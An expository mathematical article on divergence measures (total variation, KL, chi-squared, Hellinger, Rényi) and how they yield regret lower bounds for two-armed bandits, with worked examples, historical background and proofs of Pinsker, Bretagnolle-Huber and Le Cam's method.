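# Divergence measures in regret lower bounds, and what happens when the divergence is infinite

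## Environments, histories and regret: what a lower bound must show

A regret lower bound is an amount of reward that every trial-and-error learner must lose on at least one problem in some class, because the learner does not know in advance which problem it faces. The proofs rely on the fact that a learner that cannot tell two situations apart cannot behave well in both. Mathematicians quantify this using a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Some divergences can be infinite, in which case a proof that relies on them may give no useful bound.

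In their draft textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) trace the study of bandit problems to a 1933 article on medical trials by the pathologist William R. Thompson. He objected to trials that keep assigning treatments blindly while evidence builds up that one works better. The statistician Herbert Robbins introduced regret in 1952. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush commissioned a two-armed machine to study how people learn which arm pays better.

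### The learner and its environment

The learner interacts with an environment for T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round the learner takes an action and then sees an observation, which includes a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and new action.

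A two-armed bandit is the simplest case worth studying. Suppose there are two possible environments:

- In environment L, the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the right arm pays 1 with probability 0.4.
- In environment R, the probabilities are the other way round.

Each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The learner knows that it faces L or R but not which. The gap Δ is the difference in mean reward between the better and worse arms, which is 0.2 here.

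The definition of an environment allows much more than this. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial for newcomers to that learning framework, gives the example of a bird pressing levers for seeds, where a lever might release a seed for certain if the bird did not press it last time and with probability 0.5 if it did. A Markov decision process is also an environment. It has a state, such as a position in a maze, and the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner observes the new state and the reward, and the environment's rule uses only the latest state in the history.

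Regret is the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with the best policy for the true environment. For a bandit, the best policy plays the best arm every time, and each play of another arm loses that arm's gap on average. So regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. A learner that always plays left has zero regret in L and regret 0.2T in R. One that chooses between the arms with a fair coin each round has regret 0.1T in both.

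Every environment has some policy that is perfect for it, as the always-left learner illustrates, so no positive lower bound on regret can hold for all policies in a single environment. A worst-case lower bound states that for every policy, there is an environment in the class where the regret is at least a given amount. Equivalently, it bounds from below the minimax regret, which is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee over the class. Two environments are enough to prove such a bound. If every policy's regrets in L and R sum to at least S, then every policy has regret at least S/2 in one of them.

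Lattimore and Szepesvári require the two environments to compete, meaning that actions good in one are bad in the other, and to be similar enough that the learner cannot reliably identify the true one from what it sees. These conditions conflict because a larger gap increases the regret from each mistake but also makes mistakes easier to notice.

### One policy, two distributions over histories

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. Write a₁, x₁, a₂, x₂ and so on for the actions and rewards. In a bandit, the probability of a history is a product with two factors for each round t:

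(probability that the policy plays aₜ after the history so far) × (probability that arm aₜ pays xₜ)

The same policy therefore produces a distribution P over histories in L and a distribution Q over histories in R. For example, a policy might start with the left arm, stay if that arm gives a reward and switch if it does not. With T = 2, this policy has four possible histories.

| History | Probability in L (P) | Probability in R (Q) | Likelihood ratio P/Q |
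|---|---|---|---|
| left pays, left pays | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| left pays, left does not | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| left does not, right pays | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| left does not, right does not | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the probability of the data under L divided by its probability under R, so a ratio above 1 favours L. The policy's factors are the same in both environments, so they cancel and leave only the environments' factors, although the policy still determines which arms supply them. For continuous rewards, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

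### Total variation and the errors of a test

Suppose an outside observer reads the history and must say whether it came from L or R. Any such test amounts to choosing a set G of histories on which the verdict is "L". It can err in two ways: by answering "R" when L is true, with probability P(not G), or by answering "L" when R is true, with probability Q(G). The sum of the two is

P(not G) + Q(G) = 1 − [P(G) − Q(G)].

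The total variation between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Choosing G to make the bracket as large as possible gives the testing identity:

**smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities = 1 − TV(P, Q).**

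The best G consists of the histories whose likelihood ratio exceeds 1; ties can go either way. In the table that is only the top row, so the total variation is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and the best test's errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which sum to 0.80. Adding up the smaller of P and Q in each row gives the same 0.80. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, proves the inequality in that form. However a test classifies a history, that history adds at least the smaller of its two probabilities to the total error. This is true no matter how the test works, so the result covers every test.

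### From errors to regret

Regret is linked to testing because a learner's behaviour serves as a test of which bandit it faces. Let L and R be any two bandits with two arms, where the left arm is better by Δ in L and the right arm is better by Δ in R. Let A be the event that the learner plays the left arm more than T/2 times.

1. In L, if A does not happen, the learner has played the worse arm at least T/2 times. So its regret in L is at least (ΔT/2) P(not A).
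2. In R, if A happens, the learner has played the worse arm more than T/2 times. So its regret in R is at least (ΔT/2) Q(A).
3. The two regrets therefore sum to at least (ΔT/2) [P(not A) + Q(A)].
4. The bracket is the error sum of the test that answers "L" when A happens. By the testing identity it is at least 1 − TV(P, Q).

The result is the two-environment regret inequality:

**regret in L + regret in R ≥ (ΔT/2) (1 − TV(P, Q)).**

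For the stay-or-switch policy with T = 2, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The policy's regret is 0.08 in L and 0.28 in R. The sum is 0.36, well above 0.16, so the inequality holds.

Longer horizons are easy to work out in this example because it is symmetric. A payout on the left and a failure on the right are equally strong evidence for L, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the opposite outcomes are equally strong evidence for R. Under any policy, T rounds therefore provide exactly as much information as T flips of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, so we can compute the total variation from the binomial distribution.

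| T | ΔT/2 | Total variation | Lower bound on the sum of regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.692 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.956 | 0.44 |

The bound decreases from T = 25 to T = 100, although regret can only grow with more rounds. By round 100 the learner has almost certainly identified the environment, and a test on the whole history does not count its earlier mistakes. Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, a study of sellers who do not know what customers will pay, count these mistakes by bounding the regret in each round. The learner's choice of arm in round t is a test based on the first t − 1 rounds, so its regrets in that round under the two environments sum to at least Δ times one minus the total variation between the two distributions of those earlier rounds. Over ten rounds of the example, these bounds add up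 to 1.39 instead of 0.53, and a learner that always plays the arm the evidence favours attains this figure exactly. Dai and colleagues conclude that if the total variation is at most 1/2 before round T′, one of the two regrets is at least ΔT′/4.

The timing of information matters even more where actions have lasting effects. The *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* tutorial describes an environment, due to Marcus Hutter, in which going left at the start leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever, and a second environment with the directions swapped. Suppose the reward per round is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. A learner that goes left with probability p has regret (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so the sum is always T. The total variation between the distributions of the full history in the two environments is 1, because a single observation reveals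 which environment is true, but the learner gets that observation only after making a choice it cannot reverse.

The two-environment inequality gives the strongest regret bound when the gap shrinks as the horizon T grows. If the two payout probabilities are 1/2 + Δ/2 and 1/2 − Δ/2, with Δ = 1/√T, then the total variation stays near 0.68 at every large T, by the normal approximation to the binomial. With T = 100, the gap is 0.1 and the sum of regrets is at least about 1.6. With T = 10,000, the gap is 0.01 and the sum is at least about 16. The bound grows tenfold when T grows a hundredfold, so the minimax regret grows at least in proportion to √T. Koehler (2026), in *Lecture 4*, uses the same scaling for two coin-flip arms. *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020) gives a √T lower bound using two candidate distributions of rival bids, and it holds even for a bidder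 who sees the rival bids after every round.

The square root depends on rewards being bounded. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two means is never larger than the total variation, so a large gap implies a large total variation. Without a bound on rewards, the gap can be large even when the total variation is close to zero. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.0002, for a mean of 0.2, and the other arm always gives 0. Over ten rounds the total variation is at most 0.002, and the round-by-round argument gives a regret sum of at least 1.996, while choosing arms by coin toss achieves 2. *Minimax Lower Bounds for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kulkarni and Lugosi, 1997) proves more generally that, under fairly mild conditions on which pairs of arms may occur, random guessing attains the minimax regret.

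### Impossible events and point masses

Likelihood ratios need care when an outcome is possible in one environment and impossible in the other. A distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event impossible under Q is also impossible under P. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, because both can show either face. A double-headed coin is absolutely continuous with respect to a fair coin, but the reverse fails because the fair coin lands tails with probability 1/2 and the double-headed coin never does. A single tails therefore rules out the double-headed coin.

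A point mass, or Dirac delta, is positive probability on a single exact value. A machine that always pays exactly 0.5 has a point mass of 1 at 0.5. A machine whose payout is uniform between 0 and 1 can pay amounts arbitrarily close to 0.5, but it pays exactly 0.5 with probability zero. Neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the total variation between them is 1, its maximum. Some other divergences are infinite in such cases.

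### Why total variation is hard to use directly

Symmetry made the arithmetic easy in the coin-flip example. In general, the total variation of a history depends on the policy, and computing it from the definition means summing over every possible history. With two arms and two possible rewards, there are 4ᵀ histories, which is about a million for T = 10 and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for T = 100.

There is probably no fast way to compute the total variation exactly. In *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) considered sequences of independent coin flips, with no learner, in which each flip may have its own bias. They proved that computing the total variation between two such sequences is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no fast method is known for that counting. Fast approximations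 do exist for independent flips. For hidden Markov models, where an unseen changing state drives the observations, they cite results showing that even approximation is hard in the same sense.

A lower-bound proof also needs a formula that covers every policy and every horizon, which a numerical answer for one case does not supply. Adding up the total variations of single rounds gives a valid bound on the total variation of the history, but it is too loose to prove a √T lower bound. In the symmetric example each round contributes Δ, so the sum is ΔT and the regret inequality becomes (ΔT/2)(1 − ΔT). Its largest value is 1/8, at Δ = 1/(2T), however long the horizon. The true total variation grows like Δ√T while it is small, so Δ can be of order 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T. To get this rate, a proof can use other divergences, adding or multiplying them over the rounds and converting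 the result into a bound on total variation only at the end.

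## Measuring how far apart two distributions are, 1900 to 1983

Total variation gives the exact error of the best test, but it has no simple formula for a long history. By the late 1960s statisticians and information theorists had several other measures, most of them developed for purposes unrelated to regret. These are useful in lower bounds because the value for n independent observations follows directly from the value for one.

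A single play of the left arm in the earlier example can illustrate all of the measures. The arm pays with probability 0.6 under P (environment L) and 0.4 under Q (environment R). Logarithms are natural, and sums become integrals when the outcomes are continuous. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q throughout, because some of the measures are otherwise infinite.

### Chi-squared and Hellinger distance

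Karl Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, wanted to decide whether observed counts could plausibly differ from a theory's predictions by chance. His statistic takes the difference between the observed and expected count in each group, squares it, divides by the expected count and sums over the groups. One of his examples used W. F. R. Weldon's record of how many dice showed a five or a six in each of 26,306 throws of twelve dice. Fives and sixes came up more often than expected from fair dice. Pearson's statistic was 43.87, and he calculated that fair dice would produce deviations at least this large with probability 0.000016.

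Pearson also noticed that, for the same grouping, the statistic grows roughly in proportion to the size of the sample. Dividing by the number of observations removes this growth and leaves the chi-squared divergence between the observed frequencies P and the theoretical probabilities Q:

**χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.**

The likelihood ratio P/Q has mean 1 under Q, and its variance under Q is the chi-squared divergence. For the single play of the left arm, the divergence is 0.2²/0.4 + 0.2²/0.6 = 0.167. For Weldon's dice it is 43.87/26,306, or about 0.0017, so even a tiny divergence can be conclusive after enough throws.

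The Hellinger distance takes its name from the German mathematician Ernst Hellinger, whose 1909 work on quadratic forms in infinitely many variables had no statistical purpose. Its square is

**H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).**

The last sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common. For the single play, H² is 1 − 2√0.24 = 0.0202. Some authors leave out the factor ½, which changes the constants in every formula that uses H².

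### The Kullback-Leibler divergence and Chernoff's exponent

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence came out of information theory. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information to abstract probability spaces. Their measure is the expected log likelihood ratio under P:

**KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).**

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* gives "information for discrimination" as another name for KL. Each observation adds its log likelihood ratio to the evidence for P against Q, and KL is the average amount added per observation when P is true. In the example, a payout adds log 1.5, or 0.405, and a failure subtracts the same amount, so the average is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081.

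Abraham Wald had already used the same average in his work on sequential tests, without naming it. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, credits Kullback and Leibler with recognising its importance for sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the data relevant to the inference.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. Chi-squared is also asymmetric, while total variation and Hellinger distance are symmetric.

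Herman Chernoff's work of 1952 concerned the number of observations a test needs. He compared tests by how quickly their errors shrink as the sample grows. As Kallenberg (1982), in *Chernoff Efficiency and Deficiency*, explains, Chernoff let both error probabilities go to zero, whereas a rival approach due to R. R. Bahadur treats the two errors unequally. With n independent observations, the smallest possible error sum shrinks roughly like exp(−nC), where

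**C = −log min Σ P(x)^κ Q(x)^(1−κ), with the minimum over κ between 0 and 1.**

In the example, the minimum is at κ = ½ and C is 0.0204, so in the long run a hundred more plays divide the error sum by about 7.7. KL applies when the two errors are treated unequally. If a statistician only has to keep the probability of wrongly rejecting P below some fixed level, the probability of wrongly accepting P can shrink roughly like exp(−n KL(P‖Q)), and a hundred more plays divide it by about 3,300.

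Chernoff's exponent also describes learning among more than two candidate distributions. Cripps (2024), in *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity*, shows that when the class of candidates is finite, the pair with the smallest exponent sets the learning rate for the whole class. An infinite class can contain pairs that are arbitrarily close together, and learning is then slower than exponential.

### Rényi's family

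Other measures besides KL also add up over independent experiments. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), Alfréd Rényi asked which measures of information satisfy a short list of natural requirements. He required the measure to be additive and to be some kind of mean of the log likelihood ratios of the individual outcomes. This could be the arithmetic mean or any other mean found by applying a continuous increasing function g to each value, averaging the results and then applying the inverse of g.

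Rényi proved that only two kinds of g are compatible with additivity. A linear g gives KL. An exponential g gives what he called the information of order α, now the Rényi divergence:

**D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α), for α ≠ 1.**

As α approaches 1 from below, D_α approaches KL, so D₁ denotes KL. The reference work on the family is van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. With H² defined as above, the orders ½ and 2 recover the two older measures:

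D_½ = −2 log(1 − H²) and D₂ = log(1 + χ²).

A further useful fact is that D_α never decreases as α increases. To see why, write r for the likelihood ratio P/Q and rewrite the definition as

D_α = log (E_P[r^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1)),

where E_P is the expected value under P. This is the logarithm of a power mean of r with exponent α − 1. Exponent 1 gives the ordinary mean, exponent 0 (as a limit) gives the geometric mean, and very large exponents approach the largest value of r.

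Power means increase with the exponent because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean. For exponents 0 < s < t, the function x^(t/s) is convex, so E_P[r^t] ≥ (E_P[r^s])^(t/s). Raising both sides to the power 1/t gives the claim. The same argument works for negative exponents, with the inequality reversing twice. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the result is a chain:

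**2H² ≤ D_½ ≤ KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ χ².**

For the single play of the left arm, the five values are 0.0404, 0.0408, 0.0811, 0.154 and 0.167. The step from KL to chi-squared also follows from the concavity of the logarithm, which gives KL = E_P[log r] ≤ log E_P[r] = log(Σ P²/Q) = log(1 + χ²), where r = P/Q.

Van Erven and Harremoës show that D_α is the same at every order if P is Q conditioned on some event. For example, if Q is a fair die and P is a die that shows only even faces, each equally often, D_α is log 2 for every α. They also describe a pair of continuous distributions whose KL divergence is finite even though D_α is infinite at every order above 1.

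### f-divergences and the data-processing inequality

In the mid-1960s Imre Csiszár, and separately S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey, defined a class that contains most of these measures. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over the likelihood ratio:

**D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).**

| Divergence | f(t) |
|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 |
| KL | t log t |
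| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² |

A Rényi divergence of order other than 1 is an increasing function of an f-divergence, though not an f-divergence itself. Verdú notes that Csiszár extended Kullback and Leibler's results on sufficient statistics to all f-divergences. Csiszár later used f-divergences in *A Class of Measures of Informativity of Observation Channels* to generalise Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much a noisy observation reveals about its source.

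Every f-divergence obeys the data-processing inequality. Suppose that someone turns each outcome x into a new outcome y with probability W(y|x), using the same rule W whether P or Q is true. Let P′ and Q′ be the resulting distributions of y. Then

**D_f(P′‖Q′) ≤ D_f(P‖Q).**

The proof has three steps.

1. The new likelihood ratio P′(y)/Q′(y) is a weighted average of the old ratios P(x)/Q(x). The weights are Q(x)W(y|x)/Q′(y), which sum to 1 over x.
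2. By Jensen's inequality, f of this average is at most the average of f(P(x)/Q(x)) with the same weights.
3. Multiply both sides by Q′(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes D_f(P′‖Q′). On the right, the probabilities W(y|x) sum to 1 over y, which leaves D_f(P‖Q).

Under the stay-or-switch policy from the earlier table, for example, the distributions P and Q over the four histories have a KL divergence of 0.162 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.361. If an observer learns only whether both plays of the left arm paid, the other three histories merge into one outcome, and the divergences fall to 0.118 and 0.298. The total variation stays at 0.20, because the history with two payouts is the event on which P and Q differ most.

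In a regret proof, the observed event is something the learner did, such as playing the left arm more than half the time. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the event's probabilities in the two environments is at most the divergence between the distributions of the history. This holds for every f-divergence.

### What happens with n independent samples

Write Pⁿ for the distribution of n independent observations from P. The likelihood ratio of the whole sample is the product of the likelihood ratios of the single observations, and this gives four rules:

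- KL(Pⁿ‖Qⁿ) = n KL(P‖Q)
- D_α(Pⁿ‖Qⁿ) = n D_α(P‖Q)
- 1 + χ²(Pⁿ‖Qⁿ) = (1 + χ²(P‖Q))ⁿ
- 1 − H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = (1 − H²(P, Q))ⁿ

For independent observations, the likelihood ratio r = P/Q is the product of the ratios for each observation. KL takes the logarithm of r, which turns the product into a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The χ², Hellinger and Rényi divergences use expected values of powers of r. Under Q, the expected value of r² is 1 + χ², that of √r is 1 − H², and that of r^α is the sum inside the Rényi divergence. Because the observations are independent, each of these expected values is the product of the expected values for the individual observations. The Rényi formula then takes a logarithm, so its values add.

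The stay-or-switch history follows these rules because it carries the same information as two independent flips of the 0.6 or 0.4 coin. Its KL divergence is 0.162, twice the 0.081 for one flip. Its 1 + χ² is 1.361 and its overlap is 0.96, which are the squares of the values for one flip, 1.167 and 0.9798.

Chi-squared therefore grows exponentially with the sample size. After 100 flips, the KL divergence in the example is 8.1, while the chi-squared divergence is about five million. Chi-squared is still useful for comparisons involving a mixture of many alternatives, because it expands into a sum over pairs of them.

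### Converting a divergence into total variation

A lower bound on regret needs an upper bound on total variation. The standard conversion from KL is Pinsker's inequality, named after the Soviet mathematician Mark Pinsker:

**TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).**

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026), a study of parallel sampling, uses calculus to prove that KL(P‖Q) is at least twice the square of the total variation between P and Q. Let A be the event on which P and Q differ most, and write a = P(A) and b = Q(A). By the data-processing inequality, KL(P‖Q) is at least the KL divergence between two coins with heads probabilities a and b. With b fixed, the coin divergence and its first derivative in a are both 0 at a = b. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. Integrating twice from a = b shows that the coin divergence is at least 2(a − b)², and |a − b| is the total variation.

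For the single play of the left arm, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.2014 on the total variation, which is actually 0.2. The bound is this close because the second derivative is close to 4 when the probabilities are close to ½. Once KL reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and gives no information, since total variation never exceeds 1.

Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published an inequality in 1978 and 1979 that does not have this problem:

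**1 − TV(P, Q) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P‖Q)).**

The left side is the error sum of the best test, and the right side is positive whenever KL is finite. Rogers proves this with two standard inequalities, and keeping track of one more term gives a slightly stronger result.

1. For each outcome x, let m(x) be the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and M(x) the larger. The sum of m over all outcomes is 1 − TV. The sums of m and M add up to 2, so the sum of M is 1 + TV.
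2. At every outcome m(x)M(x) = P(x)Q(x). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σ √(mM))² ≤ (Σ m)(Σ M). Hence (Σ √(PQ))² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV).
3. The sum Σ √(PQ) equals E_P[√(Q/P)]. Since the logarithm is concave, log E_P[√(Q/P)] ≥ ½ E_P[log(Q/P)] = −½ KL(P‖Q). Hence (Σ √(PQ))² ≥ exp(−KL(P‖Q)).
4. Together these give (1 − TV)(1 + TV) ≥ exp(−KL(P‖Q)). Since 1 + TV is at most 2, the inequality follows.

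Without the last simplification, step 4 gives TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that Pinsker's inequality is tighter than this square-root form up to a KL divergence of 1.594, after which the square-root form is tighter. A proof can use the smaller of the two bounds, as *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) does for n samples. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant ½ in the exponential form to e^(−1/e), or about 0.692. That version is tighter than the square-root form when KL is large and looser when it is small.

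A problem in causal inference shows the practical difference. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares outcomes among people who received a treatment with the outcomes that would follow if everyone with the same characteristics received it. If a person with those characteristics gets the treatment with probability e, the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions is at most −log e. When e is 0.5, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.59 and the square-root form by 0.71. When e is 0.1, Pinsker's bound is above 1 and the square-root form gives 0.95. Bounding total variation directly, without going through KL, gives tighter bounds of 0.5 and 0.9.

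Hellinger distance bounds total variation from both sides:

**H² ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − (1 − H²)²).**

The upper bound is step 2 of the proof above, since Σ √(PQ) is 1 − H². The lower bound holds because the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so 1 − TV ≤ 1 − H². *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states both bounds using a definition of H² that is twice as large.

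With n samples, these bounds and the multiplication rule put the total variation between 1 − exp(−nH²) and √(2nH²), where H² is the value for one sample. On the order of 1/H² samples are therefore enough to tell P from Q reliably, and no test can do it with far fewer. Lucien Birgé used Hellinger distance for this reason in his 1983 work on estimation in large classes of distributions.

KL gives no such guarantee in the other direction, because a rare outcome can make it large. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, and one of them has probability 0.01 under P and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under Q. The total variation is 0.01, so the best test is barely better than guessing and its error sum is 0.99. But KL is about 2.25, so Pinsker's inequality gives only a trivial bound, and Bretagnolle-Huber gives an error sum of at least 0.053. The Hellinger bound gives at least 0.90.

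*The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) identifies exactly when this cannot happen. KL is at most a constant times H² if and only if the part of KL from outcomes with a likelihood ratio above 4 is also at most a constant times H². In the example, that part is 2.26 and H² is 0.005. The *Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality* gives a simpler sufficient condition. If every outcome has probability at least η under Q, then KL is at most (2/η) TV².

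For chi-squared, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives TV ≤ ½√χ². Total variation is half the average distance of the likelihood ratio from its mean, 1, and the average distance from a mean is never larger than the standard deviation. The bound is useful when χ² is below 4.

### Two Gaussians

The measures are easy to compare for two normal distributions with variance 1, where P has mean 0 and Q has mean μ. At a point x, the log likelihood ratio is μ²/2 − μx. Under P the average of x is 0, so KL is μ²/2. For the Rényi divergence, completing the square in the exponent gives

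∫ P^α Q^(1−α) dx = exp(−α(1 − α)μ²/2),

and so D_α = αμ²/2. The formulas for chi-squared and H² follow from the orders 2 and ½. In the table, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With n samples, nμ² replaces μ² everywhere, so 100 samples with μ = 0.1 are as informative as one sample with μ = 1.

| Measure | Formula for one sample | μ = 0.1, one sample | μ = 0.1, 100 samples |
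|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 | 0.040 | 0.383 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − exp(−μ²/8) | 0.00125 | 0.118 |
| Rényi, order ½ | μ²/4 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| KL | μ²/2 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Rényi, order 2 | μ² | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | exp(μ²) − 1 | 0.01005 | 1.718 |

For a single sample, the order-2 Rényi and chi-squared divergences almost coincide, at about twice KL. By 100 samples chi-squared is clearly pulling away. The conversions then give these lower bounds on the sum of the two error probabilities:

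| Samples | KL | Exact error sum | Pinsker | ½ exp(−KL) | Hellinger | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.530 | 0.345 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.205 | empty |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.114 | empty | 0.0034 | 0.042 | empty |

At 1,000 samples, the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is still positive, but it is about thirty times smaller than the true error sum. Chernoff's exponent C is μ²/8 for these Gaussians, so the true sum falls roughly like exp(−nμ²/8), while the bound falls faster, like exp(−nμ²/2).

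This matters for working out how many samples a reliable test needs. If both error probabilities are at most δ, then 2δ ≥ ½ exp(−n KL), which rearranges to n ≥ log(1/(4δ))/KL. (Rogers states the slightly weaker version with 8δ in place of 4δ.) For μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 644 samples, but the test actually needs 2,165. Both numbers grow like 1/μ², so the bound has the right dependence on μ. The underlying inequality is less loose in proofs of worst-case regret, because the gap can be chosen so that the KL divergence of the whole history is around 1 or below.

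### Le Cam's two-point method

The remaining step is to show that an unavoidable testing error implies an unavoidable loss. The general technique is named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, for his 1973 work. It applies most directly when the data are n independent samples and nobody chooses what to observe.

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate an unknown number θ from n samples, with squared error as the loss. Rogers sets out the argument as follows.

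1. Choose two possible values of θ that are a distance 2s apart, with distributions P and Q for a single sample.
2. Turn the estimator into a test by choosing whichever of the two values is closer to the estimate.
3. If the test chooses wrongly, the estimate is at least s away from the truth, so the squared error is at least s².
4. The expected squared errors under the two values therefore sum to at least s² times the error sum of the test, which is at least 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ).
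5. The larger of the two is at least half the sum. By Bretagnolle-Huber it is at least (s²/4) exp(−n KL(P‖Q)).

This bound holds for every estimator, because step 2 does not depend on which one is used. For Gaussians with variance 1, the KL divergence per sample is (2s)²/2 = 2s², and the bound is largest at s² = 1/(2n), where it equals 1/(8en), or about 0.046/n. The sample mean has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the bound has the correct rate, but its constant is too small by a factor of about 22.

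Other conversions recover some of that factor. With the best s for each, Pinsker's inequality gives 0.074/n, the Hellinger bound gives 0.103/n, and the exact total variation gives 0.166/n. The remaining factor of six comes from reducing estimation to a test between two values, so a better divergence cannot remove it.

The two-environment regret inequality is the same method with a different loss, in which ΔT/2 takes the place of s². Since T rounds of the symmetric bandit are equivalent to T independent coin flips, the rules for independent samples apply. With payout probabilities ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2, the KL divergence per flip is Δ log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), which is about 2Δ² when Δ is small. By Pinsker's inequality the total variation after T rounds is at most about Δ√T, and so

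regret in L + regret in R ≥ (ΔT/2)(1 − Δ√T), approximately.

The right side is largest at Δ = 1/(2√T), where it equals √T/8. With T = 10,000, the sum of regrets is at least 12.5. Bretagnolle-Huber gives a lower bound of 7.6 for the same gap. KL works where adding up the total variations of single rounds did not, because it grows with the square of the gap. Its total over T rounds is about 2Δ²T, which stays small even when Δ is of order 1/√T.

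Most bandit problems lack this symmetry. One arm may provide more information than another about which environment is the true one, so the amount of information in the history depends on which arms the policy pulls.

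## Regret in one given environment, from Lai and Robbins (1985) onward

A learner that chooses its own data also determines how much it can find out. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 in two environments, while the right arm gives one with probability 0.4 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Only plays of the right arm help to distinguish the environments, so a learner that always plays the left arm will never find out which one it is in, however long the horizon.

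### The divergence decomposition

The KL divergence between the distributions over histories in two environments has a simple formula that holds for every policy. Let P_a and Q_a be the reward distributions of arm a in the two environments, let P and Q be the resulting distributions over histories, and let N_a(T) be the number of times the learner plays arm a in T rounds.

1. As before, the policy's own probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio of a history. What remains is log(P/Q) = Σ log(P_a(x)/Q_a(x)), with one term per round, where a is the arm played and x the reward.
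2. Fix the history before some round and the arm a that the learner then plays. In the first environment the reward comes from P_a, so the expected value of that round's term is KL(P_a‖Q_a).
3. Averaging over the choice of arm, each round contributes the sum over arms of the probability that the learner plays a, times KL(P_a‖Q_a). Adding up these probabilities over the rounds gives the expected number of plays.

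The result is the divergence decomposition:

**KL(P‖Q) = Σ_a E_P[N_a(T)] KL(P_a‖Q_a).**

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive it from the chain rule for KL, which is the round-by-round addition in these steps. They note that it also holds if the learner uses what it has seen to decide when to stop.

In the example, each play of the right arm contributes KL(0.4‖0.7) = 0.192 and each play of the left arm contributes nothing. The stay-or-switch policy with T = 2 plays the right arm only if the left arm fails in the first round, so its expected number of right-arm plays is 0.4 and the KL divergence of the history is 0.077. The expected counts are taken in the first environment, so exchanging P and Q can change both the counts and the per-arm divergences.

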